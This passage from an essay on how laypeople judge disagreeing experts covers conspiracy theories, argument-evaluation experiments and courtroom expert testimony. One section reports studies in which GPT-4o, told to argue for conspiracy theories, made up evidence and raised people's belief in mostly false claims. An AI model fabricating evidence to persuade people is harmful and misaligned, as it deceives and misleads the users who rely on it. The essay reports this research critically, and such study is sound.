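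The philosopher Steve Clarke disagrees. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks believers can usually confine their distrust to particular people and issues. Dentith adds that when an institution takes part in a conspiracy, only a few of its members need to know about it. These replies work well for a small plot like Watergate but less well for the demolition theory, because its supporters have to explain why experts all over the world agree.

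In a 2002 paper, Clarke proposed a different test, which is whether a theory belongs to what the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos called a degenerating research programme. Researchers in such a programme keep changing their secondary assumptions to protect their main claim from new evidence, and they make no successful new predictions. Clarke contrasted the journalists who investigated Watergate with people who believe that Elvis Presley faked his funeral. The journalists' theory led to correct predictions about how the people involved would behave, whereas the Elvis theory led to none, for example about unusual behaviour by his relatives.

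Some conspiracy theorists never state their theory precisely enough to defend it against objections. In *Conspiracy Theories and the Internet* (2007), Clarke argues that harsh criticism online discourages them from spelling out their theories. His main example is the demolition theory.

Napolitano explains that a vague theory is easier to defend against contrary evidence. A theorist might claim only that the attacks were part of a conspiracy whose members are hiding the truth. If it turned out that nobody had planted explosives, the theorist could say that the conspirators had done something else. The more detailed theory that they planted explosives implies that investigators should find residue, so their failure to find enough counts against it. A believer can always add that the investigators lied, but Napolitano considers such repairs ad hoc.

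Vagueness also has a disadvantage. Suppose an investigation could end in either of two findings. The vague theory fits both equally well, so each has a probability of 50% if the theory is true. Under a rival theory, one of them has a probability of 90%, and investigators report that one. Their report favours the rival by 1.8 to 1 (0.90/0.50), even though it doesn't contradict the vague theory.

Napolitano calls a belief self-insulated when the believer uses the conspiracy itself to dismiss any contrary evidence he could normally encounter. She argues that nobody can rationally hold a self-insulated belief about an actual event. He would have to be certain of it from the start, or every such piece of evidence would have to be equally probable whether or not the conspiracy existed. Some evidence does meet that second condition, such as a denial that guilty and innocent officials are equally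 likely to make. But finding no explosive residue is less likely if explosives were used than if they weren't. She reserves the term "conspiracy theory" for self-insulated beliefs, so by her definition two people can accept the same story and only one of them be a conspiracy theorist.

### The price of ten answers

The theorist's answers can lower the probability of his theory even if none of them sounds far-fetched. Suppose the engineer mentions ten facts that seem to count against it, and he has to add an assumption to account for each. Given the theory and the assumptions he has already made, each new assumption has a probability of 0.7. The probability that all ten are true is then

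0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.028.

If the conspiracy theory needs these assumptions to explain the ten facts, the probability of all ten given the theory is about 3%. If all ten were practically certain on the engineer's account, they favour that account by about 35 to 1 (1/0.028). A listener who began with even odds should then give the conspiracy theory a probability of less than 3%, and one who began 90% sure of it should come down to about 20%.

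A listener who counts rebuttals would score the debate ten to nothing for the theorist. Each answer weakened his case by a factor of only about 1.4 (1/0.7), which is easy to overlook. He may well also know more about the alleged anomalies than the engineer does.

The ratio is smaller if the engineer's account doesn't fit the facts perfectly either. If each of the ten had a probability of 0.9 on her account, given the earlier ones, all ten together would have a probability of about 0.35 and would favour her by about 12 to 1.

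The theorist could also replace his ten assumptions with a single large one, that the conspirators control everybody who investigates them. If this has a probability of 0.05 given the theory, and the theory can't explain the ten facts without it, those facts still favour the engineer's account by 20 to 1. If he says instead that his theory always included this control, the facts don't count against it, but this larger theory starts with only a twentieth of the original's probability.

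### Whether a novice can see the price

A novice can do part of this accounting by writing down what she must believe to accept each answer and how many new people it adds to the plot. For example, she doesn't need to know engineering to notice that "The investigators lied" is an extra claim and that the theorist has given no independent evidence for it.

She will find it much harder to judge how probable the extra claims are. Smuggling in explosives a little at a time may sound feasible until she learns that, as Napolitano says, cutting through steel beams vertically would take an enormous amount of thermite. She must also judge how well the rival account fits the same facts. She can easily see why a fire would leave no explosive residue, but she may not know how it would affect the chemistry of the dust.

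Counting assumptions can also mislead the novice, because honest experts make them too. When Lund said that silt blocked the gaps in the clay, he added a claim to protect his view of the wells. But someone could drill at one of the gaps and find that he was wrong. The novice can ask the theorist to commit himself in a similar way by saying how much thermite there was, who carried it, and what he would expect to find if he were mistaken. If he answers, he gives his opponent something to test. If he keeps changing the details or refuses to give any, she can at least tell that he has succeeded in the debate while taking very little risk of being proved wrong.

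She may also learn something from a failed search. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Keeley's later view that a lack of evidence should lower a conspiracy theory's credibility if people have searched hard for it and similar searches have found evidence in similar cases.

### True theories also answer every objection

A novice who distrusts any theory that explains everything would also distrust the theory that the Earth is round. Anyone who asks why the horizon looks flat, or why people in Australia don't fall off, will get an answer. These answers need no new assumptions, because they rely on the Earth's size and gravity, which were already part of the theory. Sailors can use the same figure for the Earth's size to calculate how far away a lighthouse will drop below the horizon.

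Good scientists sometimes add an assumption to save a theory. In the 1840s, Uranus was not following the path Newton's theory predicted. Astronomers assumed an unseen planet was pulling on it, calculated where this planet should be, and found Neptune close to that position in 1846. Mercury's orbit also departed slightly from the predictions, and astronomers again assumed an unseen planet, but nobody found it. A novice would have had little reason to prefer one assumption to the other when astronomers first made them.

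Philosophers called particularists think people must judge each conspiracy theory on its own evidence. Generalists think a theory deserves less credence simply because it is a conspiracy theory. Real conspiracies make the generalist view harder to defend. Keeley lists several typical features of unwarranted conspiracy theories, such as contradicting the official story and relying on errant data, but admits that Watergate and the Iran-Contra affair have all of them. The accepted account of September 11 also describes a conspiracy, by al-Qaeda. Pigden, in *Complots of Mischief*, argues that neither Keeley nor Clarke has shown anything intellectually suspect about conspiracy theories as such.

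Clarke has since moved towards this view. According to Charles Sturt University's *When conspiracy theorists win; study examines conspiracy theories*, his 2024 paper examines conspiracy theories that later became official accounts, and rejects generalism.

The particularists are right that a novice shouldn't rate a speaker lower merely for alleging a plot. Dentith thinks people usually give conspiracies too low a starting probability because they underestimate how common conspiracies have been. But a higher starting probability won't make a theory likely if it needs many unsupported assumptions. If the theory in the example started at 10% instead of 1%, its probability would still be only about 0.3% after its ten answers.

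### When an AI model answers the believer

An opponent who had studied the theorist's anomalies might do better than the engineer. Costello, Pennycook and Rand tested something close to this in *Science* in 2024, using a large language model that could reply to each person's own evidence. *Just the Facts* (2026), a follow-up, explains that participants named a conspiracy they believed in, gave their reasons, and rated their belief in the AI model's restatement of their account. The model then argued against that account with reasons and evidence, and on average their belief fell. This early result suggests that many believers are not as closed to evidence as Napolitano's definition requires. She leaves open how many are, as a question for empirical research.

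*Just the Facts* points out a weakness in this measure. The restatement often included the participant's evidence, so a lower rating might mean only that he had given up one of his reasons. Someone could accept that steel weakens before it melts and remain just as sure that the government destroyed the towers.

An AI model can argue for a conspiracy theory as persuasively as against one. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and randomly assigned them to a model that argued for or against it. In the first experiment, 1,092 people talked with a version of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, that would follow almost any instruction. Belief started at about 55 on a scale from 0 to 100. It fell by 12.1 points when the model argued against the theory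 and rose by 13.6 when it argued in favour. The difference in size between these effects may be due to chance. Across the experiments, an automated fact-check rated 91% of the participants' theories as false.

Participants also said they learned more new information from the arguments for the conspiracy, and rated them as stronger, at an average of 4.11 out of 5 compared with 3.84 for the arguments against. This may be because they had chosen theories they already found partly credible. Even so, people who judged by the quality of the arguments would usually have favoured the wrong side. Large changes of mind were more often in the right direction, however. Of those who heard the case against the theory, 16% moved at least 40 points towards the model's side, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

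A second experiment, with 814 people and the ordinary version of GPT-4o, had similar results. The model made up some of its evidence, and 22.8% of its checkable claims were false when it argued for a conspiracy, compared with 4.5% when it argued against one. In a third experiment, with 818 people, Costello and colleagues told the model to use only accurate arguments. It raised belief by only 4.6 points when it argued for a conspiracy, but still lowered belief by 11 points when it argued against one. Therefore, much of its earlier success in promoting conspiracies probably came from false claims that participants couldn't check, though the instruction may also have made it argue less forcefully.

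After the first experiment, the researchers told participants who had heard the case for a conspiracy that the model had misled them, then had the model rebut its own false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. The researchers' announcement may have caused part of this fall, because it gave participants a reason to distrust everything the model had told them earlier. A novice who listens to a conspiracy theorist and an engineer gets no such announcement, and has only the engineer's word that the theorist's claims are false.

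## How well non-experts tell strong arguments from weak ones

Costello and colleagues' participants rated the case for a conspiracy as stronger than the case against it, but they may have reasoned well from false premises, since the AI model had made up some of its evidence. To find out whether laypeople can tell who is arguing better, psychologists have to separate how people judge reasoning from what they know about the facts.

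Judging an argument also takes several abilities. Suppose Holt says that a supplement improves memory, because patients who took it for a month did better on a second memory test than on their first. If he adds that the manufacturer has been in business for eighty years, a listener can notice that this is irrelevant. She can also spot the faulty inference if she realises that the patients might have improved anyway after practising on the first test. But if Holt cites a trial with sixty patients, a comparison group and a complicated statistical analysis, she has to judge how strongly this technical evidence supports his claim, which is much harder. The best-known experiments test whether people notice irrelevance and faulty inferences, so they reveal little about how well people weigh technical evidence.

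### Who decides which argument is strong

Researchers need to know which arguments are strong before they can say whether people recognise them. One method is a pretest, in which they show a group of people some arguments and call the most convincing ones strong. If a second group then prefers the same arguments, this shows only that the two groups agree, and both may be making the same mistake.

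Logic gives researchers a standard that doesn't depend on opinion. A circular argument, for example, gives no support to its conclusion however many people like it. But many good everyday arguments are also invalid in formal logic. For example, the fact that Grove's radiation oncologist had never seen a colostomy is some evidence that his treatment doesn't lead to one, but it isn't proof. In a review of research on reasoning, the psychologist Hugo Mercier describes a shift from classical logic to standards, such as Bayesian ones, that better capture the strength of everyday arguments.

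By a Bayesian standard, an argument is strong if its evidence has a high likelihood ratio. If the oncologist had treated thirty patients without seeing a colostomy, that record would favour a rate of zero over a rate of one in fifty by only 1.8 to 1. With two hundred patients, the ratio would be about 57 to 1. Formal logic treats both arguments as invalid, although the second is far stronger. But researchers need to know the probabilities to use the Bayesian standard, and experts who disagree often disagree about these probabilities.

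Researchers can also ask experts to rate the arguments, but this works only if the experts agree. An expert may also reject an argument because she knows that its conclusion is false, so a layperson who accepts it may lack her knowledge rather than her skill in reasoning.

### Puzzles that listeners can check

Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, though it may seem impossible to tell without knowing whether Linda is married. If she is married, she is looking at Patrick, who isn't, and if she isn't, Paul is looking at her. Anyone who follows this argument can see that it is correct, no matter who gives it.

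In *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (2014), Trouche, Sander and Mercier tested whether people respond to arguments or to the confidence of whoever gives them. In their first experiment, 42 students in Paris solved three short mathematical problems. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but the tempting answer is 10. After each problem, the students read a justification that an earlier participant had given for a right or a wrong answer.

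When students with a wrong answer read an argument for the right one, they switched to it in 45% of cases. No student with the right answer switched to a wrong one. The printed arguments had no tone of voice and no phrases such as "it's obvious", so confidence can't explain the difference.

In *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, Claidière, Trouche and Mercier found that a counterintuitive correct answer spread through large groups when people could discuss it, but spread little or not at all when they could only show one another their answers. This is evidence against the possibility that some students changed their minds just because they saw another answer and checked their own.

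Discussion can greatly improve people's answers. Trouche and colleagues cite a 1998 study by Moshman and Geil of the Wason selection task, a puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. In small groups, 70% to 80% of participants solved it, compared with 10% to 20% of people working alone.

Mercier explains such results by saying that people evaluate reasons better than they produce them. In an interview with ProSocial World (2018), he and Dan Sperber describe people as biased and lazy when they produce reasons, but more objective and demanding when they evaluate other people's. *How Minds Change* (McRaney, 2022) describes an experiment Trouche led to test this idea. People wrote arguments for their own conclusions, and the researchers then tricked them into evaluating some of these arguments as someone else's, which made them more thoughtful critics of their own reasons.

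People can judge arguments better than they produce them and still judge them badly. They may also be critical only when they have a position to defend. In her dissertation, the psychologist Sarah von der Muehlen describes a 2014 study by Hoeken and van Vugt. Participants who were asked to defend a claim applied the proper tests to arguments from analogy or expertise only when those arguments went against it. A novice who has not yet taken a side may examine both experts' arguments less critically than someone who disagrees with one of them.

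### Why puzzles differ from experts' disputes

Psychologists call problems like the bat and ball "intellective" tasks because they have a demonstrably correct answer within a verbal or mathematical system. Someone who hears that the ball costs 5 cents can check the answer by adding $1.05 and $0.05, but a patient who hears that a drug prolongs life can't repeat the trial. The puzzle also contains all the information needed to solve it, whereas an expert can always mention another study.

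Trouche and colleagues chose problems on which arguments were most likely to matter, because they wanted to show that people can follow good arguments and mostly disregard confidence, not that people usually do. People don't always do so even on easy mathematical problems. In a 1997 study by Zarnoth and Sniezek, which Trouche and colleagues cite, in twelve pairs the more confident member had the wrong answer to such a problem, and seven of those pairs adopted it.

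Confidence seems to matter even more when nobody can demonstrate the answer. According to Trouche and colleagues, Koriat found that weighting each member's judgment by their confidence can reproduce the outcome of group discussions of perceptual or general knowledge questions. A villager listening to two groundwater specialists is more like the members of these groups than like someone checking the price of a ball.

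### Students and scientists judge the same arguments

Laypeople can also recognise some faults in arguments about questions that have no demonstrable answer. In one of the studies that von der Muehlen reviews, van Eemeren, Garssen and Meuffels found that people rated strong arguments as more reasonable than fallacies. In a later study by the same researchers, students rated personal attacks as unreasonable, but less so when the attacks looked like critical questions about a speaker's authority. A novice who hears one expert question another's competence may therefore have trouble telling a personal attack from a fair question.

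In *Judging the Plausibility of Arguments in Scientific Texts*, von der Muehlen and her colleagues (2016) tested people on arguments closer to those that experts use. They compared 20 first-year psychology students with 20 psychologists who had finished or nearly finished a doctorate. Participants read two texts about theories of smoking, each with 22 items, and judged whether each item was plausible. The researchers had written a fallacy into five items per text, such as a circular argument, an overgeneralisation or a false choice between two options. They told participants to judge the quality of the argument and set aside their own opinions. Participants thought aloud during one of the texts so that the researchers could record how they reached their judgments.

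| | Students | Scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Weak arguments they rejected | 58% | 76% |
| Strong arguments they accepted | 81% | 85% |
| Fallacies they identified by type | 39% | 60% |
| Judgments based on whether the reason supported the claim | 12% | 47% |
| Judgments based on intuition | 44% | 27% |
| Average time per judgment | 24 seconds | 34 seconds |

The difference on weak arguments was large (d = 1.20), while the difference on strong ones may be due to chance. One weak argument was that some people react more sensitively to nicotine because they are more susceptible to it. A scientist noticed that the reason only restated the claim. A student missed this fault and instead gave an opinion about smoking, objecting that some people are simply more addicted than others.

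These percentages can show how far a listener should trust her own judgment of a reply. Suppose that half of the replies in a debate are faulty and that she judges them as accurately as the students did. If she rejects a reply, the probability that it is faulty is 75%, or 0.58/(0.58 + 0.19). If she accepts one, the probability that it is sound is only 66%, or 0.81/(0.81 + 0.42). It would be 78% if a scientist accepted the reply. A listener who counts the replies that seem good to her will therefore do better than guessing, but her count will include many bad replies.

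She would probably do worse than this in a real dispute, because the researchers chose fallacies that people should be able to detect without training, and the students were reading about a familiar topic in their own subject. But in a debate, an opponent may point out the fallacy for her, whereas the students had to find each one alone.

With only 20 people in each group, the exact figures are uncertain. The scientists may have done better because they knew more psychology, had more practice reading arguments, or had already been selected by the university for their ability. The Psychologist's report on the study notes that it would be interesting to know how well their skill extends to other topics. If most of that skill comes from knowledge of psychology, a clever and careful layperson can't acquire it just by learning a list of fallacies.

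Von der Muehlen cites evidence that teaching helps. Larson, Britt and Kurby (2009) found that high school and college students had difficulty judging even arguments with a single claim and a single reason. The students paid more attention to whether the reason supported the claim after they were taught how arguments are structured and given immediate feedback. This habit helps a listener only if she understands the reason.

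### Explanations that mention the brain

People who know a fact tend to overestimate how many others know it, which psychologists call the curse of knowledge. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008) used this finding to test whether people can recognise an empty explanation. The good explanation was that people have trouble switching their point of view, so they mistakenly project their knowledge onto others. The bad one only restated the finding, by saying that people make more mistakes judging what others know than judging what they know themselves.

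The researchers also wrote a version of each explanation that mentioned brain scans and the frontal lobe circuitry involved in self-knowledge. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* notes that the added neuroscience was irrelevant mainly because it only restated what readers already knew in terms of the brain.

*Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) reports that the original experiments included 81 novices, 22 students in a neuroscience course and 48 neuroscience experts. All three groups preferred the good explanations, but mentioning the brain made the bad explanations more satisfying to the novices and students. It did not have this effect on the experts, who found the good explanations less satisfying when they contained irrelevant neuroscience.

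The explanations with neuroscience were also longer, and people might prefer longer explanations. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, therefore varied length and neuroscience separately. On a scale from −3 to 3, participants rated good explanations at 0.58 on average and bad ones at −0.13. Explanations with neuroscience averaged 0.34 and those without it 0.11. Long explanations averaged 0.34 and short ones 0.12. Quality therefore mattered about three times as much as either neuroscience or length. If the effects of neuroscience and length add up, together they would raise a rating by about two-thirds of the difference between a good explanation and a bad one.

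These averages make people look fairly hard to fool, but a second experiment is more worrying. When 255 people compared a good explanation directly with a bad one, they usually chose the good one, but not when only the bad one contained neuroscience. This is closer to a dispute between experts, where a listener hears two accounts of the same facts and one speaker may use more scientific language. In a third experiment, with 159 people, plain references to the brain were as persuasive as technical terms, so a listener can't protect herself just by distrusting technical language.

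Later studies mostly support the effect of irrelevant neuroscience on how people rate explanations, but suggest that it is small. Väth and colleagues report that Bennett and McLaughlin found a mild effect on laypeople in a meta-analysis of 60 experiments with 13,800 participants. In Väth and colleagues' own online replication, 430 people with varying expertise gave 1,624 ratings, and irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings mostly among those with less expertise. In their classroom experiment, however, 887 students each rated one explanation of the curse of knowledge, and the good explanation received its highest ratings without the neuroscience. This experiment used only one finding, and the results varied considerably from year to year.

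Pictures seem to add very little to a text's credibility. An early study suggested that a brain image makes the accompanying text more credible, but Michael, Newman and colleagues could not confirm this in ten experiments with nearly 2,000 people (*On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, 2013).

The replication also raises doubts about how well people judge explanations that don't mention the brain. On the same scale from −3 to 3, Väth and colleagues' participants gave good explanations an average of 0.89 and bad ones 0.20, although the bad ones didn't explain anything. Even some academics with years of experience in neuroscience or related fields gave bad explanations two or three points. A related study by Hopkins and colleagues had found that, in several sciences, people prefer explanations that contain irrelevant information from a more basic science. FORRT's *The seductive allure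 is a reductive allure*, an entry in a record of replications, reports that a later attempt found neither this preference nor a clear effect of quality (p = 0.062). Because that p-value is just above the usual threshold of 0.05, it is only weak evidence that quality made no difference.

Participants in these experiments rated how satisfying an explanation was. People can find a circular explanation satisfying without changing their minds, so these ratings are better evidence of what appeals to people than of what they would come to believe.

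### Prior beliefs and easy texts

People's beliefs can affect how sound a study seems to them. In *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations*, Scurich and Shniderman (2014) had people read a newspaper article about a neuroscience study. Participants judged the study sound when its result agreed with their beliefs, but criticised the same study when it didn't. Weisberg and colleagues (2015) point out that nobody read a version without neuroscience, so the experiment can't show how much the neuroscience contributed.

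Abendroth and Richter (2021) say that people who encounter an unfamiliar scientific controversy often judge claims by whether the claims fit what they already know or believe. A novice who has no opinion about groundwater may still believe that quarries are bad for villages, and that belief could make Marsh's arguments seem better to her.

People may also fail to notice that they are out of their depth, especially if a text is easy to read. Lisa Scharrer and colleagues (2017) tested this in *When science becomes too easy*. According to Fradera, a writer for the British Psychological Society, the participants were 73 Germans with an average age of 34 and varied educational backgrounds. They read popular articles and texts written for experts. Times Higher Education's *Public more likely to ignore experts if science is too easy* reports that people were more likely to make a firm recommendation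 without deferring to expert advice after reading the popular articles than after reading the texts for experts.

This somewhat supports Nguyen's hypothesis that a feeling of clarity makes people stop inquiring, though the sample was small. The researchers attribute the effect to readers overestimating their own abilities. A good explanation can justify some extra confidence, but a popular article usually leaves out the complications that make experts hesitate, so it can make a difficult question look like one anybody could settle.

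The same thing could happen when two experts simplify their arguments for an audience. The simpler arguments may help a listener understand what the experts disagree about, but may also make her too confident in her own verdict. She would then put too much weight on an impression that may be only slightly better than a guess.

### Recognising a rebuttal in an unfamiliar field

Suppose Reyes answers Holt's claim about the supplement by saying that the patients did better because they had already practised on the first test. A listener needs to know only that people improve with practice to see that this reply is relevant and that, if true, it weakens Holt's evidence. The ability to recognise a relevant reply probably carries over to unfamiliar fields better than other skills for judging arguments, as long as the speakers use ordinary words.

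If Reyes says instead that brain scans link memory to the hippocampus, he has given no reason to doubt that the supplement works. The neuroscience experiments suggest that a novice may miss this, because a reference to the brain can sound like part of an explanation even when it explains nothing. She would do better to ask Reyes how the scans show that the patients would have improved without the supplement than to judge how scientific he sounds.

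A layperson may find it hard to spot a faulty inference, because she has to understand why the evidence was supposed to support the claim. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin called this link between evidence and claim the warrant. Von der Muehlen and colleagues asked students to identify the warrant and four other parts of an argument in short texts. The students labelled the warrant correctly only 25% of the time, little better than guessing, compared with 68% for the rebuttal, a condition under which the claim would not hold. Some students may not have known what a warrant was, so the test doesn't prove that they missed the link itself. But a listener who does miss the link can't tell whether an attack on it succeeds.

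Suppose, finally, that Holt replies that a comparison group took both tests without the supplement and improved less. The listener can see that this answers Reyes's point about practice. If Reyes then says that too many patients dropped out of the comparison group, the listener can understand why this might matter, since those who left may have differed from those who stayed. To decide whether the dropouts invalidate the result, she would need to know how many left, why they left, and how the researchers accounted for them in the analysis. Nothing in these experiments suggests that a novice can judge that. She can often recognise that a speaker has offered a relevant rebuttal, and sometimes that it rests on a bad inference, but she usually can't tell whether a technical rebuttal is correct or how much it weakens the opposing argument.

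## Jurors and opposing expert witnesses

Jurors may have to decide a lawsuit that depends on a technical rebuttal, even if they can't tell whether the rebuttal is correct. Dillon (2018), in *Expertise on Trial*, gives an example based on a US Supreme Court case, *General Electric v. Joiner*. Bob, an electrician, has lung cancer. He is a chain smoker with a family history of the disease, but he blames polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), chemicals in the transformers he worked with. Most scientists don't believe that PCBs cause lung cancer in humans, but Bob finds two professors of medicine, both nationally recognised experts on PCBs, who think the chemicals could have caused his. Dillon asks how jurors should choose between these experts and two doctors with equally good credentials who read the same studies and reach the opposite conclusion.

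Unlike most laypeople, these jurors have some help from lawyers on each side, whose job includes finding weaknesses in the other side's evidence, so an expert is unlikely to go unchallenged. But the lawyers also choose the experts and prepare them to testify. As early as 1858, the Supreme Court complained that opposite opinions from professed experts "may be obtained to any amount".

Suppose only 10% of toxicologists would support Bob's claim. If his lawyer asks twenty of them at random, the chance that at least one will support it is 88% (1 − 0.9²⁰). The jurors then hear one expert on each side, even though the field is split nine to one. The company's expert can tell them about the split, but Bob's expert may dispute it.

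A lawyer who finds several willing experts can pick the one who makes the best impression. The Jury Expert, a publication for trial lawyers and consultants, published an overview of persuasion research, followed by advice on selecting and preparing witnesses. The worry that people can acquire debating skill without knowledge therefore applies to trials too.

### What the judge checks first

Saks (2023) describes an old fear that laypeople give expert testimony too much weight. US judges screen expert witnesses partly because of this fear. In federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires an expert to be qualified by knowledge, skill, experience, training or education. The testimony must help the jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, and come from reliable methods that the expert has applied reliably to the case. A December 2023 amendment made explicit that the side offering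 the expert must show that the testimony more likely than not meets these requirements.

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court explained how to assess the reliability of an expert's method. Judges can consider whether a test could show the method to be wrong, how often it produces errors, whether it relies on peer-reviewed publications, and whether scientists in the field generally accept it. Most state courts have adopted at least part of this approach.

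Jurors who assume that the judge has vouched for both experts may be wrong. Chief Justice Rehnquist complained that *Daubert* would force judges to become "amateur scientists". Faigman makes a similar complaint in *Overcoming Judicial Innumeracy*, on the grounds that judges are former law students and many people study law after finding they are not suited to medicine or engineering. Judges also seldom assess an expert's methods unless the opposing side asks them to, and Dillon notes that a lawyer may have tactical reasons not to ask.

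Once a judge has admitted expert testimony, the court relies mainly on competing evidence, the lawyers' arguments and cross-examination to test it. In cross-examination, unlike in the debate between Reyes and Holt, each expert answers the other side's lawyer rather than the other expert. The lawyer chooses the questions and can press for a yes or no. An expert who needs five minutes to explain why neither answer is right may look evasive to jurors, though his own side's lawyer can question him again afterwards. His performance therefore depends partly on how well he knows his subject and partly on how well he copes with a hostile lawyer.

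### Brewer's comparison with tossing a coin

In *Scientific expert testimony and intellectual due process*, Brewer (1998) imagines that mathematicians disagree about whether Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem. Somebody suggests that about twelve non-mathematicians should listen to both sides and decide. Few people who cared about the truth would trust this procedure, but Brewer thinks American courts use one disturbingly close to it.

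Brewer, as Dillon summarises him, considers four ways a juror might reach a justified belief about the science. One is to assess the experts' scientific reasoning herself. Brewer quickly rejects this, because a juror who could do it wouldn't need an expert.

A juror could instead apply general rules of reasoning, such as the rule that a person shouldn't contradict himself. Brewer accepts these rules, but he thinks only a small share of experts' mistakes are obvious enough for a layperson to notice. A juror probably won't know if an expert misuses a complicated statistical method.

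A juror could also judge by demeanour. Brewer sees no reason to think that a persuasive manner has any particular connection with the truth of what a scientist says. The connection is weakest where people can pay for demeanour, as they can in a trial. Suppose that in ordinary life 60% of people who know a subject speak confidently about it, and 30% of people who don't know it do too. A confident manner then has a likelihood ratio of 2 as evidence of knowledge. If lawyers refuse to call anyone who sounds unsure, nearly every expert in court will sound confident, and the ratio will be close to 1.

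Finally, the juror could judge the experts by their credentials. But to know which credentials matter, she needs some reason to trust the people who award them. Dillon considers this manageable in practice, because people can rely on familiar signs such as university posts and advanced degrees. The more serious problem is that opposing experts often have equally good credentials, as they do in Bob's case.

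Brewer concludes that when sincere experts with roughly equal credentials disagree, a layperson will on average choose between them no better than chance. He calls such a choice epistemically arbitrary, meaning she has no good reason to believe one expert over the other. A verdict that depends on such a choice violates what he calls intellectual due process, the principle that a legal decision is legitimate only if the reasoning behind it isn't arbitrary in this way.

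This principle concerns the juror's reasons as well as how often she is right. Dillon compares her with a court that tosses a coin to decide whether a traffic light was red. The court might get the colour right, but nobody should accept its verdict. As a remedy, Brewer proposes that a single person wear "two hats", with both the legal authority to decide the case and enough scientific training to understand the evidence.

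Judges without such training may not do much better than jurors. *Judicial strategies for reviewing conflicting expert evidence* (2016) examined a representative sample of Israeli injury cases in which medical experts disagreed about how impaired the injured person was. It argues that judges resolve these disputes partly with rules of thumb, which sometimes replace close study of the evidence.

Cross-examination helps jurors apply general rules of reasoning more than Brewer's argument suggests. A juror might never notice that an expert's testimony contradicts a paper he wrote earlier, but a lawyer who has spent months preparing can read her both passages. The lawyer can do the same to a good expert who changed his mind because of new data, so the juror still has to tell a real contradiction from an apparent one.

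Brewer's objection to demeanour also doesn't dispose of Goldman's proposal, which is mainly about rebuttals.

### Ribeiro's reply

Ribeiro agrees that no criterion, or set of criteria, will let a layperson make a justified choice in every case where experts disagree, and he thinks people should stop looking for one. Testimony can be reliable in different ways across fields, and even within one field over time, so a criterion that fails in one case may work in another.

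Credentials may settle a dispute about PCBs between a toxicologist and a dentist, but not one between two toxicologists. A juror in the second case might still learn that one of the toxicologists had misquoted the study he relied on. That would give her a reason to trust him less, even though misquotation would not help jurors choose between experts in most other trials.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that jurors can never make a justified choice. It is a weaker objection to Brewer's comparison with a coin toss, which he limits to sincere experts with similar credentials. A juror also needs to know which criterion to use in a given case. Sometimes this is easy, as with the misquoted study, but she may need scientific training to tell whether an expert's publications are in the right branch of toxicology.

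Brewer's claim that laypeople will choose no better than a coin is partly a prediction, so experiments can test it.

### Honest and dishonest experts in a laboratory

Courts rarely find out for certain which verdict was correct. In *Competition in the Courtroom*, Boudreau and McCubbins (2009) therefore gave people two-choice math problems from the SAT, an American university admissions test. Participants had 60 seconds per problem. They earned 50 cents for a correct answer, lost 50 cents for a wrong one, and could leave a problem blank at no cost.

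Some participants worked alone. The others first heard from two "experts", who were fellow participants chosen at random for that problem and shown the correct answer. One expert received 50 cents for each person who answered correctly, and the other 50 cents for each person who answered wrongly. Participants knew that one expert wanted to help them and the other wanted to mislead them, but not which was which. Both experts were free to lie. The experts sat behind partitions while the experimenter read out their answers, so nobody could judge them by their voices.

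Boudreau and McCubbins then varied the rules. In some versions, an expert who lied paid a penalty of $15, $5 or $1. In others, the experimenter checked the experts' answers, either every time or with a 50% chance, and replaced any false answer with the correct one before reading it out. In some of these versions, the expert also lost $1 or $2 if the experimenter caught a lie.

In the version closest to Goldman's exchange, the experts could argue with each other. Each had three chances to give a reason for an answer and respond to the other expert. They could pick correct or incorrect reasons from a list or write their own. The participants read a transcript of the whole exchange. In one variant, an expert had to pay $1 for each reason he gave.

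The table shows estimated average earnings per problem, in cents. The higher-scoring group had SAT mathematics scores of at least 680, and the other group had scores from 450 to 660. A problem counted as hard if fewer than half of the people working alone solved it. Because the estimates come from a statistical model, a few are above the possible maximum of 50.

| What participants received | Lower-scoring group | Higher-scoring group | Easy problems | Hard problems |
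|---|---|---|---|---|
| No experts | 9 | 16 | 29 | 2 |
| Competing experts' answers only | 7 | 19 | 25 | 13 |
| Answers and free reasons | 27 | 34 | 45 | 12 |
| Answers and reasons at $1 each | 24 | 35 | 41 | 12 |
| $15 penalty for lying | 35 | 36 | 53 | 40 |
| $5 penalty for lying | 34 | 34 | 50 | 34 |
| $1 penalty for lying | 28 | 32 | 44 | 36 |
| Answers always checked | 26 | 32 | 45 | 38 |
| Always checked, $1 penalty | 37 | 35 | 53 | 42 |
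| Always checked, $2 penalty | 38 | 37 | 55 | 53 |
| 50% chance of a check | 32 | 29 | 50 | −9 |
| 50% chance of a check, $1 penalty | 20 | 16 | 35 | 43 |
| 50% chance of a check, $2 penalty | 29 | 39 | 45 | 14 |

The lower-scoring group earned about as much after hearing two competing answers as they would have alone. When the experts also gave free reasons, the group's earnings rose from 7 to 27 cents. If nobody left a problem blank, the group answered 77% of problems correctly instead of 57%.

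Both groups clearly did better when they could read the experts' reasons. Boudreau and McCubbins also say that reasons closed the gap between the groups, because the remaining difference was no longer statistically significant. This overstates the change, since the gap was 12 cents when the experts gave only their answers and 11 cents when reasons cost $1.

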